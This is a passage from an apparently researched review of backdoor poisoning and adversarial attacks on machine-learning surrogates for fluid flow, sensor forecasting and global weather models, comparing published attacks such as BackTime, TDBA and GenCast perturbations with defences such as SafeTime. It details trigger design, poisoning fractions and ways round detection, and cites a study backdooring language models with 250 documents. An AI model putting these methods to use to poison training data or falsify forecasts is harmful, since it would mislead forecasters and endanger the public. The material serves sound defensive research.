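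In the wrong-output control, the attacker swaps the outputs but adds no bump. Nothing in the input then indicates which answer applies, so the network averages the two, as in the Taylor-Green example earlier. For Burgers' equation, the two flows differ by about 0.76, so mixing in 40% of the wrong one should produce an error of about 0.30 on ordinary inputs. The measured error was 0.244, roughly as expected and far too high to go unnoticed. The backdoor needs the bump so that the network doesn't give false answers on ordinary inputs.

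In this control on Navier-Stokes, the network was trained without bumps, and adding one raised its error from 0.173 to 0.708. The same bump might cause large errors in an unpoisoned model, though those errors would not necessarily resemble a flow at another viscosity.

The shuffled control pairs each marked input with a wrong-viscosity output from a different starting flow. For Burgers' equation, its success rate is 100%, the same as the real attack's, although the predictions are 36% away from the intended wrong flow. The network probably outputs values near zero when the input contains the bump, because the average of many unrelated flows is close to zero. A prediction of zero has an error of exactly 1 relative to the correct flow whenever that flow is stronger than the wrong-viscosity one, and the measured error was 1.023. The high-viscosity flow is weak and therefore closer to zero than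 the correct flow is, so a near-zero prediction counts as a success. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a working backdoor unless the predictions are also close to the intended wrong flow.

Shuffling the outputs raises the clean error more on Navier-Stokes, from 0.019 to 0.304. This supports the explanation that the network learns the backdoor easily because the false outputs match their inputs. But with only 128 training examples, some of the increase may come from the network memorising the shuffled outputs.

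The controls for DeepONet on Burgers' equation isolate the cause less clearly, because Liu and Liang ran them with a larger bump than in the main result and altered 70% of the data instead of 50%.

### How much data the attacker has to alter

The main results come from altering 30–50% of the training data, far more than an attacker could expect to change unnoticed. But the complete results in the appendix show that an FNO can learn the switch from much less altered data. The table below gives the success rates for Burgers' equation when the viscosity changes only fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05.

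| Data altered | Bump height 0.05 | Bump height 0.2 | Bump height 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With a bump of 0.2, altering 5% of the data, or 50 examples, was enough for the attack to work. The error on clean inputs was 0.007, and predictions on marked inputs were within 3.5% of the wrong flow. With a bump of 0.05, the attack failed even with 400 altered examples. In these tests, success depended on whether the network could detect the bump, not on the number of altered examples.

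The faint bump also made the attack easier to notice. With 40% of the data altered, the clean error rose to 0.107, because the network could hardly distinguish marked inputs from ordinary ones and partly averaged the two answers. For larger changes in viscosity, the faintest bump worked with some random seeds and failed with others. Liu and Liang ran 50 more campaigns on Burgers' equation to map where the attack succeeds. Success rates were again near zero at the lowest settings and rose towards 100% as the bump and the altered fraction grew.

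The FNO was similarly easy to poison on the other problems. On advection-diffusion, altering 5% of the data gave a 100% success rate and a clean error of 0.003 for a tenfold change in diffusivity. On Navier-Stokes, the attack succeeded on every marked input after altering 20% of the data, or about 26 flows.

DeepONet resisted the backdoor more on Navier-Stokes. When the viscosity changed from 0.001 to 0.05, its predictions on marked inputs stayed closer, on average, to the correct flow than to the wrong one at every setting Liu and Liang tried, including those with half the data altered. The FNO's predictions did move towards the wrong flow, but the margin was only about 0.05 with 30% of the data altered. The margin was small because the two flows differed by only about 6%, as even a fiftyfold change in viscosity has little effect on a smooth flow over a short enough time.

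By contrast, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, backdoored language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents per model, or 0.00016% of the training text for the largest. Liu and Liang did not vary the size of the training set within a problem, so it is unclear from their results whether the number or the share of altered examples matters more for flow models. If the number matters more, a large simulation archive would be easier to poison than percentages such as 5% or 20% suggest.

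### Small grids and large changes in viscosity

These experiments are much smaller than an engineering simulation. Their grid has 576 points (24 by 24), while the turbulence simulation described at the start has 134 million. A bump that covers a noticeable part of a small grid might have less influence on a large one, or an attacker might need a stronger bump to get the same effect. Liu and Liang say that larger grids could change the size of the trigger and how each network responds to it, and that any claim about deployed systems needs a separate study.

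The changes in viscosity are also very large, ranging from 40-fold to 200-fold in the main results and at least 50-fold in every Navier-Stokes test. At a speed and length of 1, raising the viscosity from 0.001 to 0.2 lowers the Reynolds number from 1,000 to 5. An engineer who compared the two flows would probably see that something was wrong. A more dangerous attacker would choose a false viscosity close to the real one, so that the answers remained believable.

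Nobody has shown that the switch works for such a small change. In the advection-diffusion problem, raising the diffusivity by 10% would change the output by a few per cent at most. The FNO's clean error on this problem is 0.3%, so the network is probably accurate enough to represent the difference. But learning the switch would reduce the training loss much less than in the published tests, so training might stop before the network had learned it.

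### How easily someone could spot the trigger

The trigger in every test is a smooth bump at a position fixed for each problem. For Burgers' equation, it is centred a quarter of the way across the domain. A bump of height 0.8 adds about 0.46 at the grid points on either side of its peak and 0.09 at the next points out, so it is a conspicuous spike in a starting flow made of six sine waves. Liu and Liang accept that a screen for unusual inputs might detect it, and leave less obvious triggers to future work. They test each network only with the bump it was trained on, so it is unclear whether a weaker or slightly shifted bump, perhaps one that occurred naturally, would set off the backdoor.

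Comparing the average values of each input and output would also expose every example altered with this trigger, even if the person checking did not know the correct diffusivity. Advection and diffusion move a substance without creating or destroying any, so the average must stay the same at any diffusivity. The original starting states average zero because they consist of sine waves. The bump raises the input's average to about 0.03, but the attacker's false output comes from the state without the bump and still averages zero.

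A similar test works for the Navier-Stokes data. In a periodic box, where fluid leaving one side re-enters at the opposite side, vorticity must average zero. Adding a bump that is positive everywhere makes the average nonzero, so the marked input is not a possible flow. Checking the average would detect the bump in the training data and in inputs later given to the trained network. However, a trigger with equal positive and negative parts would pass both this test and the earlier one, so they work against this particular bump but not against the attack in general.

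The false output, though physically valid on its own, is also not an exact solution for the marked input at any viscosity, because a solver would treat the bump as part of the flow. In the advection-diffusion problem with the correct diffusivity, a bump 0.8 high would still be about 0.25 high at the end of the simulation, but the output that the attacker pairs with the marked input shows no trace of it.

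### Which checks should work

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because they use unmarked inputs, on which the network behaves correctly. Searching for the best-fitting viscosity, as in the previous section, would also return the correct value for those inputs. If the network predicts only the final state, a defender would have to compare its output with solver results at several viscosities, because computing the residual requires a rate of change, which a single snapshot doesn't provide.

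Liu and Liang distinguish between checking whether a prediction looks like a valid flow at some viscosity and checking whether it is the right flow for the declared viscosity. In an appendix, they apply both checks to the six main results. On marked inputs, all six networks' predictions were closer to the wrong flow than to the right one, so a check against the declared viscosity flags all six. The FNO predictions were within 4% of the wrong flow and could pass a check that accepts any viscosity. The DeepONet predictions for Navier-Stokes were 18% away from the wrong flow, so a strict version of that check might reject them too.

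This audit reuses the errors from the main results and does not test a working validation system. A second audit uses the same errors to determine which viscosity a user would infer from the prediction. This inference stands in for a decision such as choosing a wing design. Liu and Liang describe both audits as illustrations.

They expect a laboratory to catch the attack if it checks individual examples against the intended viscosity, or keeps signed records that tie each input-output pair to the solver settings that produced it, but they tested neither defence. Signed records would fail if the attacker controlled the system that creates or signs them, because the false links would then carry valid signatures. The records also offer little protection to someone who receives only the trained network and can't inspect the archive behind it.

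## Backdoors in weather and sensor forecasting models

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that forecast many measured series at once, such as traffic counts, electricity use or the readings of a weather station. These models learn only from past readings, with no physics built in, and they predict how each series will continue rather than a flow field. Several groups have tested the same attacks on the same public data, and their results don't always agree.

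Weather, one of the standard data sets, contains 52,696 readings of 21 quantities, taken every ten minutes at a station in Jena, Germany. The attacks below alter the time series that a forecasting model trains on. A separate section covers attacks on the inputs of trained global weather models, such as the one in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025).

### How sliding windows spread a poisoned value

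A forecaster reads the last L values of each series, or channel, and predicts the next H. The training program makes its examples by sliding a window along the record one step at a time, so a single reading is part of the answer in some examples and part of the input in others. As Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, point out, an altered stretch of k readings enters

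L + H + k − 1

windows. Most of the experiments use L = H = 12, so one false reading appears in 24 examples and a stretch of 11 appears in 34.

Few of those windows train the model to link the trigger to the false pattern. If a trigger of four readings comes directly before a false pattern of seven, only one window has the whole trigger in its input and the whole pattern in its target output. The next six have the whole trigger in the input and progressively less of the pattern in the target. The other 27 contain only fragments, or have the trigger and pattern both in the input or both in the target.

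The attacks typically start at 3% of the time steps, in 30% of the channels. Each one alters 11 readings, so up to a third of the values in an attacked channel are false. If the attacker spread the attacks evenly, nearly every training window would contain some false data.

### BackTime

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on forecasting models of this kind. Later attacks have improved on it, but most keep its basic set-up, in which the attacker alters the training series and later inserts the trigger into live readings, while the victim chooses and trains the model.

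The attacker first looks for moments when an ordinary model forecasts badly, because Lin and colleagues found these the easiest to poison. At each of these moments, the attacker replaces four readings with the trigger and the next seven with the false pattern. Both are built on the last genuine reading, with the trigger departing from it by at most 0.2 standard deviations and the pattern by at most 0.4. Lin and colleagues tried three patterns: a cone that rises and falls back, an upward trend, and a rise followed by a deeper fall.

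The trigger's shape varies with the data. A small network compares the slow variations of the attacked channels to find which ones behave alike, since a trigger that works on one channel should work on similar ones. A second network then computes each trigger from the six readings before it. To train this generator, the attacker alternates between fitting a stand-in forecaster to the poisoned data and adjusting the triggers so that the forecaster's predictions follow the false pattern. This approximately solves the two-level problem described at the start. An extra penalty makes the trigger fluctuate above and below zero, like ordinary noise.

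The table gives the results for the cone, averaged over three forecasting models. PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08 are Californian traffic data, and ETTm1 comes from electricity transformers. "Distance from pattern" is the average gap between the forecast and the false pattern, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Data set | Clean error, trained on clean data | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from pattern, trained on clean data | Distance from pattern, random trigger | Distance from pattern, BackTime |
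|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

On the PEMS03 dataset, a triggered forecast follows the false pattern about as closely as an ordinary forecast follows the real traffic. Even a simple trigger had a large effect on the Weather dataset, where one random trigger, repeated at random times, moved forecasts most of the way to the false pattern.

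The Weather results are also puzzling, because the poisoned models were a third more accurate on clean inputs than the clean models. Obioma and colleagues later found the opposite across five data sets, where models trained on clean data had errors 10.7% lower on average than models trained on BackTime's data. The description of the Weather data set is also inconsistent. An appendix to *BACKTIME* describes hourly records from nearly 1,600 US locations, but the paper's table lists 21 variables and its reference leads to the Jena station.

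Lin and colleagues also ran two anomaly detectors on the poisoned series. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with the highest score on the Weather dataset. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the same detectors on other data and got scores of up to 0.80 on one set of electrical transformer readings, so BackTime is sometimes easier to detect.

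BackTime is also less effective on longer forecasts. When Xiang and colleagues tested 96-step forecasts on the Weather data, BackTime reduced the average distance from the false pattern only from 0.80 to 0.69, in standardised units. Their own attack, BadTime, reduced it to 0.24, and it still worked at 720 steps on data from electrical transformers. But BadTime requires the attacker to run the training as well as alter the data, as a dishonest contractor could.

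### Delayed patterns

In BackTime, the false pattern has to begin immediately after the trigger, at the same moment in every attacked channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) removed this restriction with an attack called TDBA. Its motivating example is an attacker who wants forecasts to show congestion on a main road in one hour and on its side roads in half an hour.

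TDBA gives each channel its own delay and encodes it in the trigger. The trigger generator receives an extra input for each channel, a smooth bump centred on the step where the pattern should start. Training gives more weight to examples that contain the whole trigger and much of the pattern, and less weight to those with long delays. A separate loss term keeps the rest of the forecast accurate.

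On Weather, the better of two TDBA versions came within 3.48 of the false pattern on average, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. A simpler method, which copies the readings that come before natural lookalikes of the pattern, reached 7.39. BackTime was at a disadvantage in this test because Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime generator for each fixed delay, then scored them all on test data in which every channel had its own random delay. On PEMS03, the gap was much smaller, with 17.21 for the better TDBA version and 22.04 for BackTime.

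The version with the best Weather score also raised the average clean error to 15.63, compared with 10.69 for BackTime. The other version is more worrying because it scored 3.68 with a clean error of 10.81, close to BackTime's. The delays were short in every test, since a seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, or 50 minutes for the weather station. Each model also learned only one false pattern.

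Obioma and colleagues retested both attacks with a measure that separates the effect of poisoning from coincidence. They counted how often a triggered forecast was closer to the false pattern than to what really happened, then subtracted the rate for the same model without the trigger. For BackTime, the rates were 79.5% with the trigger and 15.1% without it, a difference of 64.4 percentage points. For TDBA, they were 54.0% and 35.5%, a difference of 18.5 points.

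The same TDBA triggers moved models trained on clean data by 20.7 points. If a trigger resembles readings that naturally come before a rise, even a model trained on clean data will forecast a rise. Much of what looks like a delayed backdoor may therefore be an ordinary evasion attack. BackTime's triggers moved clean models by only 11.5 points, so most of its effect comes from the poisoned data.

### Why earlier defences struggled

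In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from other fields to forecasting and found that they either had little effect or needed data already known to be clean. Filters that evaluate whole examples failed because most channels in a poisoned example are clean and mask the poisoned ones. Other defences flag examples that a network learns unusually fast, but the training losses of poisoned and clean examples became similar within a few passes through the data.

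Their own method, TimeGuard, assesses each channel separately and trains only on the windows it classifies as reliable. On Weather, it raised the distance between BackTime's triggered forecasts and the false pattern from 15.9 to 66.5, with almost no change in error on clean data. But in later tests by Obioma and colleagues, the share of triggered Weather forecasts that were closer to the false pattern than to the truth fell only from 88% to 69%.

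### A defence that looks for repeated answers

Obioma and colleagues published a different defence, SafeTime, in November 2026. It ignores the trigger and examines the answers that the attacker has planted. Since a network trained on squared error learns the average answer, as in the earlier examples, its forecast for a triggered input shifts by

E[Δ | input with trigger]

where Δ is the difference between the planted answer and the natural one, and E denotes the average. If the attacker makes every planted answer different, the differences cancel and the network learns nothing. Some shared component has to recur, however much the triggers vary. In both BackTime and TDBA the planted patterns were copies of one another apart from their starting level, with a correlation of 1.000.

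Real series also contain repeating patterns, especially daily ones. SafeTime finds moments when one or more channels change in a way that is unusual for the time of day, then measures how similar the readings around those moments are. It repeats the measurement 200 times, each time shifting every moment by a random number of whole days. The similarity stays the same after the shift for a morning rise in traffic but falls for a planted pattern. SafeTime flags a channel if the difference between its original and shifted similarity is unusually large compared with other channels, then checks that the pattern remains after subtracting the part that can be predicted from unflagged channels.

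After flagging a channel and before making that last check, SafeTime searches for windows that match the repeated shape and marks them as possibly poisoned. It doesn't have to find them all, because it replaces every training target in a flagged channel with an estimate from the unflagged channels. It leaves out the marked windows when fitting that estimate. SafeTime doesn't change the inputs, so a trigger in the training data is now followed by an ordinary continuation.

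Across all the poisoned versions of the five data sets, SafeTime flagged 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels and 124 genuine ones. On the clean data sets, it wrongly flagged 16 of 1,177 channels. SafeTime reduced the effect of BackTime's poisoning from 64 percentage points to 1.3 and that of TDBA from 18.5 to 3.0. The average clean error also fell, by 8.0% for BackTime and 3.9% for TDBA. Across six forecasting models and four published attacks, the largest remaining effect was 12.4 points.

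Obioma and colleagues also tested attackers who knew SafeTime's algorithm and could run it on their own poisoned data. When the attackers varied the planted patterns, SafeTime still found 351 of 352 attacked channels. They succeeded by restoring every flagged channel to its original values and leaving only the one electricity channel that SafeTime had missed poisoned. The attack's effect was then 56.5 points before the defence and 55.9 after it.

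### Where SafeTime does worse

Half of the 16 false alarms came from Weather, where SafeTime flagged 8 of the 21 clean channels. Replacing the answers for those channels raised the average clean error by 4.4%, and by 37% for one of the six models. Weather has so few channels that each false alarm removes a large share of the data behind the estimates. All but four of its channels can be predicted almost exactly from the others, as dew point can from temperature and humidity. Under another published attack, SafeTime flagged nine clean Weather channels and tripled the clean error from 10.1 to 30.3.

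SafeTime also assumes that most channels have not been attacked. It usually still worked when BackTime attacked half of them, but for one model trained on electricity data, SafeTime found only 1 of the 160 attacked channels and left the backdoor almost intact. It also missed a much smaller attack, on a single traffic channel with few events and a small trigger, though that attack had an effect of only 13.5 points.

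### What might carry over to flow surrogates

Nobody appears to have tried these attacks or defences on a flow surrogate, so the comparison is an inference. The window arithmetic should apply to any surrogate trained on stored sequences. A model that predicts one snapshot from the previous one has L = H = 1, so an altered snapshot enters only two training pairs, once as an answer and once as an input. With longer sequences, like those of Turbulent Flow Net, it enters many more. Longer sequences also make it risky to divide windows at random between training and testing, because neighbouring windows share readings and the same false values would end up in both sets. The forecasting experiments avoid this by testing on the last 20% of the record.

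Rollout could make a backdoor either worse or harmless. The forecasters in the short-range tests output all 12 steps at once and never use their own predictions as input. A surrogate in rollout does, so after one triggered step it would continue from a false state. A chaotic flow would amplify the resulting error in the flow's details, while a strongly damped flow might damp it out. An attacker could also try to make the triggered output contain the trigger, so that the backdoor would activate again at every step.

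Flow fields are much harder to alter unnoticed than unrelated sensor channels. Suppose an attacker treats each grid point as a channel and, as BackTime allows, adds 0.4 standard deviations to the horizontal velocity at one point. On a grid with 64 points per unit of length, the usual estimate of ∂u/∂x at the two neighbouring points changes by

0.4 / (2/64) = 12.8

standard deviations per unit length. For a velocity that varies as sin 2πx, the steepest natural slope is only about 8.9 in the same units. The false value would therefore leave a large divergence in a flow that should have none, and even a simple mass-conservation check would find it.

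The wrong-physics backdoors in the previous section avoid this problem because their false answers are valid flows. They would probably also be harder for SafeTime to find, because each false answer depends on its own starting flow and no single shape has to recur. A defender would have to search instead for the recurring effect of the wrong viscosity, such as weaker small eddies. SafeTime's repair would also fail because relinking an example replaces the whole output field, leaving no genuine channels from which to estimate the right answer.

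## Tampered observations in AI weather forecasting

AI weather models are global flow surrogates trained on records of real weather. Researchers have shown that small changes to a trained model's input can make it forecast storms that will not happen or miss ones that will. These are evasion attacks rather than poisoning, but weather services archive the observations they use for forecasting, so a false reading could in principle enter a later model's training data.

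### From observations to training data

A global model needs the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a regular grid. Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites measure the weather at other places and at irregular times. Data assimilation turns their measurements into a gridded estimate. It starts from a short-range forecast, called the background, and adjusts it towards the new observations. For one quantity at one grid point, with background b and n observations yᵢ, the aim is to find the value x that minimises

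(x − b)² / σ_b² + Σᵢ (x − yᵢ)² / σ_o²

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the background and the observations. If these are equal, the answer is a plain average:

x = (b + y₁ + … + yₙ) / (n + 1)

An attacker who shifts one observation by d therefore shifts the estimate by d/(n + 1), which is half of d for a lone sensor but only 1% of d for one observation among 99. The next background comes from a forecast based on this estimate, so the effect of repeated tampering accumulates. If the forecast carries the error forward unchanged, the shift approaches d/n. Repeated tampering could eventually pull the estimate to a lone sensor's false value, but would barely increase the shift caused by one observation among 99. Real systems are more complicated because they adjust millions of values together, reject observations that differ too much from the background, and correct steady biases in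 satellite data.

A reanalysis repeats this process for past decades with a single version of the forecasting system. The best-known one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and describes the global atmosphere hour by hour. Most leading AI weather models were trained on ERA5, and regional archives also build on it. CERRA, a detailed reanalysis for Europe, takes its starting and boundary conditions from ERA5 (Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni, 2025, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting*), so an error in ERA5 could pass into CERRA.

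### False storms and hidden storms

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that produces a set of possible forecasts from the same starting conditions. They assumed the attacker has the model's weights, which Google has published, and can slightly alter the two most recent gridded states. The attacker chooses a false forecast and uses the model's gradients to find the changes that move its output furthest toward that forecast. GenCast makes each prediction by removing random noise in 40 steps. Tracing the gradients through all 40 would take too much computation, so Imgrund and colleagues approximated the process with two steps.

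The researchers picked 100 large towns and cities and a random date in 2022 for each, then tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. On average, this required adding about 0.08% noise for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain. At the highest noise level they allowed, 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature or 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours.

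The same method could hide real events. An altered forecast starting two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan peaked in 2020 showed the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and fading before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. For the European heat wave of 2006, it lowered the predicted temperature too far, to 5–10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would be unlikely to believe in the middle of a hot summer.

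### How small the changes were

According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments it could alter every value on the grid. The percentages refer to the amount of noise added relative to the typical background error.

The meaning of 0.08% is also ambiguous. It could be the size of the changes or the amount by which they increase the total noise. The detection results favour the second reading. Imgrund and colleagues used a statistical test that flags a grid if its noise has a higher variance than expected. Changes of 0.25% in size would raise the variance by about six parts in a million, which is too little for such a test to detect because it is roughly a hundredth of the random scatter in a variance estimate from five million values. Yet the test flagged 46% of the temperature attacks by a rival method that, on average, needed less than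 0.25%. On the second reading, 0.08% corresponds to changes about 4% as large as the background error.

The difference between the two interpretations affects how feasible the attack is with real instruments. In the simple average above, one observation among 99 would have to be wrong by 8% of its typical error under the first interpretation, and by four times its typical error under the second. Quality control would probably reject an observation with the larger error.

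The test caught only 3.07% of the new attacks on wind, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on rain, even though it assumed that the defender knows the natural noise exactly. The test measures only the amount of noise. Because the attack's changes are carefully arranged, a test for patterns might do better.

### Two attacks on FourCastNet

Two other groups attacked FourCastNet, an earlier Nvidia model that uses a variant of the Fourier neural operator. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast at one place while disturbing the input as little as possible. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented WAAPO, an attack meant to make the model forecast a whole false weather pattern. Both groups assumed that the attacker has the model's weights, and both altered gridded data. The table compares their temperature tests.

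| | FABLE | WAAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | FourCastNet retrained on temperature alone, with 2,048 grid points | FourCastNet with 20 variables and about a million grid points |
| Target | Temperature 9–10 K too high or too low at one place, with smaller errors around it | A 24-hour forecast that matches conditions at 120 hours |
| Limits on the changes | No change to the broadest patterns, and a lower penalty for finer ones | Temperature only, in one test only over South America, with penalties for extreme values and abrupt edges |
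| Typical change to the input | About 0.2 K | About 16 K worldwide, or 12 K over South America |
| Result | Forecast moved close to the target | Close to the target worldwide, but not in the regional test |

FABLE uses a wavelet transform, which separates broad patterns from fine detail, and hides most of its changes in the detail. Compared with ALA, an existing attack, FABLE altered the input less than half as much but missed its target by nearly five times as much. It also disturbed the rest of the forecast about 50% more, although the paper says that FABLE consistently does better on this measure.

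Deng and colleagues tried three standard anomaly detectors on the altered inputs. One found only 7% of them. Another, Isolation Forest, found 95%, but about 35% of the inputs it flagged were clean. Since real tampering is presumably rare, nearly all of its alarms in daily use would be false.

The table's figures for WAAPO's input changes are estimates. Arif and colleagues call the changes imperceptible because their total size was 57% that of random noise in the worldwide test and 11% in the regional one. But the noise affected all 20 variables everywhere, while the attack altered only temperature. Averaged over the values the attack altered, the change is about 0.76 standard deviations worldwide and 0.59 over South America. Deng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 21 K for global temperatures. If both groups scaled their data the same way, the changes average about 16 K and 12 K,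 which forecasters could hardly miss.

In the regional test, the forecast changed over South America but did not match the intended temperatures. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes in information from the surrounding area, which weakens a local change.

An attacker can also alter the finished forecast instead of the input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) mainly changed the output of GraphCast, another DeepMind model, before a separate program used it to track tropical cyclones. For ten major storms, the program reported 75% of the false tracks they wanted. They counted a track as a success if at least half of its points lay within two degrees of the target. Securing the sensors would not prevent this attack, because it requires access to the forecast files.

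### Why the models respond so strongly

FourCastNet's forecasts barely change when random noise is added to its input, yet smaller changes of the right kind can redirect them. For small changes δᵢ to the input values, the effect on a chosen part of the forecast is roughly

Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

where gᵢ is the sensitivity of that part to value i. Random changes mostly cancel, like the measurement noise in the earlier least-squares example, but an attacker who knows the sensitivities can make every term push the same way. For N values and the same overall amount of change, the effect is then about √N times that of random noise, or some 2,200 times for a grid of five million values. A real model does not respond in strict proportion, so this is only a rough guide.

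The atmosphere is also sensitive to its starting state, so some of the response may be realistic. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes changes that correspond to plausible atmospheric states from adversarial changes that exploit quirks of the model. The GenCast attack probably relies heavily on such quirks, since an error of a few hundredths of a degree would not normally grow to 24.6 °C in two days. Running a physics-based model from the same altered grid would help show how much of the response is realistic, but Imgrund and colleagues did not report such a test.

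### Whether a tampered observation could poison training

Real attackers can alter the grid only through observations. According to Deng, Santos and colleagues, French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. The sensor readings directly determined which bets won, so an attacker would not have needed to affect a forecasting model.

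Satellites would give an attacker much wider reach, since they supply nearly 90% of the data that ECMWF assimilates. Imgrund and colleagues consider sabotage, break-ins at ground stations and falsification by a country that operates a satellite. But about 100 satellites contribute, and assimilation would dilute false data from any one of them. The attacker would also have to choose the changes before the final grid exists, because the grid is made from the altered observations. And since weather services regularly issue new forecasts, the attacker would have to keep tampering for days to maintain the false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they altered the grid directly and that the attack would need to be sustained. They expect some future systems to use a single network to forecast directly from observations, which would let an attacker compute the best changes to each instrument's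 data.

If the altered observations did reach ERA5, two altered states would make up about 0.007% of the roughly 29,000 states in 40 years of 12-hourly data. A small share does not guarantee safety, since the language-model backdoors described earlier needed only 250 documents. However, those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger.

If someone alters Monday's observations to produce a false storm warning for Wednesday, the archive will still record Wednesday's real weather. A model trained on that example would learn to predict the correct weather from the altered input. If this affected the model at all, it would probably make it slightly harder to fool in the same way.

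To poison the model, an attacker would also have to falsify the later states, and do so often enough to teach it a consistent error. Changing a stored copy of the archive would be much easier than tampering with instruments for years. Many groups train on copies prepared for machine learning, which someone with write access could alter after assimilation and quality control. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have poisoned ERA5 or the training of a global weather model.

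### Poisoned training in a regional model

Chichifoi and colleagues did poison the training of a smaller weather model, which predicted temperatures on a grid. They used CERRA temperatures for 2015–2020 and divided the map into nine regions, one for each participant. The participants trained copies of the same network on their own data, and a central server averaged their weights after each round. This arrangement, called federated learning, lets institutions train a shared model without exchanging data. The model predicted three hours ahead, with an average error of 1.5 K.

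In one attack, dishonest participants lowered all their target temperatures by 2 K. In the other, they set the temperatures in a square covering about a tenth of their region to 45 °C, the highest on the scale. The table gives the mean squared error, in K², for attacks that began in the first round. The trimmed average is a defence that discards the most extreme values before averaging.

| Attack | Dishonest participants | Ordinary average | Trimmed average |
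|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Lower temperatures | 1 of 9 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Lower temperatures | 5 of 9 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Hot square | 1 of 9 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Hot square | 3 of 9 | 4.7 | 33.4 |
| Hot square | 5 of 9 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

According to Chichifoi and colleagues, trimming fails against the hot square because weather varies so much between regions that the false updates look like normal variation, and it discards honest updates instead.

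Some of the results are hard to explain. One dishonest participant lowered the shared model's predictions by 1.9 K on average. If each participant pulls the model equally hard towards its own data, one in nine should lower them by only about 2/9 K, or 0.22 K. Chichifoi and colleagues say that repeated averaging lets the bias dominate, but the eight honest participants pull the model back in every round. Trimming should also fail when five of nine participants are dishonest, because most of the remaining values are still false. In the full results, two attacks have identical values for four error measures, which looks like a copying mistake. The experiment shows that false targets can damage a shared weather model, but other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

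Weather services compare their forecasts with measurements every day, so they would also soon notice a model that was always 2 K too cold, unless the attacker had altered the measurements used for checking. A backdoor that affected only rare storms would be harder to find, because services have few such storms to check.

### What forecasters and conventional models add

Weather services now rely on AI models when making decisions. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts the same year (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Human forecasters still have the final say (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

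Forecasters can compare several models, and an attack tuned to one AI model would not necessarily affect a physics-based one. But when the models disagree, forecasters still have to decide which is right. In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle. A forecaster who took this disagreement as a sign that the AI model had been tampered with would have rejected the better forecast.

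Imgrund and colleagues also point out that running a conventional model only when the AI predicts extreme weather would miss an attack that hides a storm, because the AI's forecast would not trigger the check. Running both models all the time avoids that problem but uses the computing time that AI models are meant to save. Even then, the two models usually start from the same assimilated data, so a large enough error in the observations would make both forecasts wrong.

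### Climate projections

Errors in a climate projection are much harder to check, because nobody can wait decades to see whether it was right. Small errors also have more time to build up. Suppose that a poisoned model adds 0.001 K of false warming at every six-hour step, and that 99.9% of any existing error survives each step. After ten days the error is only 0.04 K, far too small to notice in a weather forecast. If the model keeps running, the error levels off at

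0.001 / (1 − 0.999) = 1 K

after a few years of simulated time. A model could therefore pass every weather test and still give a seriously wrong climate.

Chichifoi and colleagues warn that an attack like theirs could hide a warming trend. To cancel warming of 0.2 K per decade, an attacker would have to lower the temperatures by a further 0.02 K each year, because a constant error of 2 K would leave the difference between years unchanged. The growing error would be very hard to see from one year to the next, but comparisons with independent station records and other reanalyses should eventually reveal it.

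Records of past weather also can't fully test how a model responds to carbon dioxide levels that have not yet occurred. For this reason, researchers often train climate surrogates on conventional climate simulations. An attacker could target those simulations by changing a physical constant before the run, as in the Turbulent Flow Net example. A defender could rerun part of a simulation or compare its results with those of other institutions' models, though those models already differ in how much warming they predict. None of the attacks on weather models described here were tested on climate projections.

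## Tampered sensor readings in a reactor heat-exchanger model

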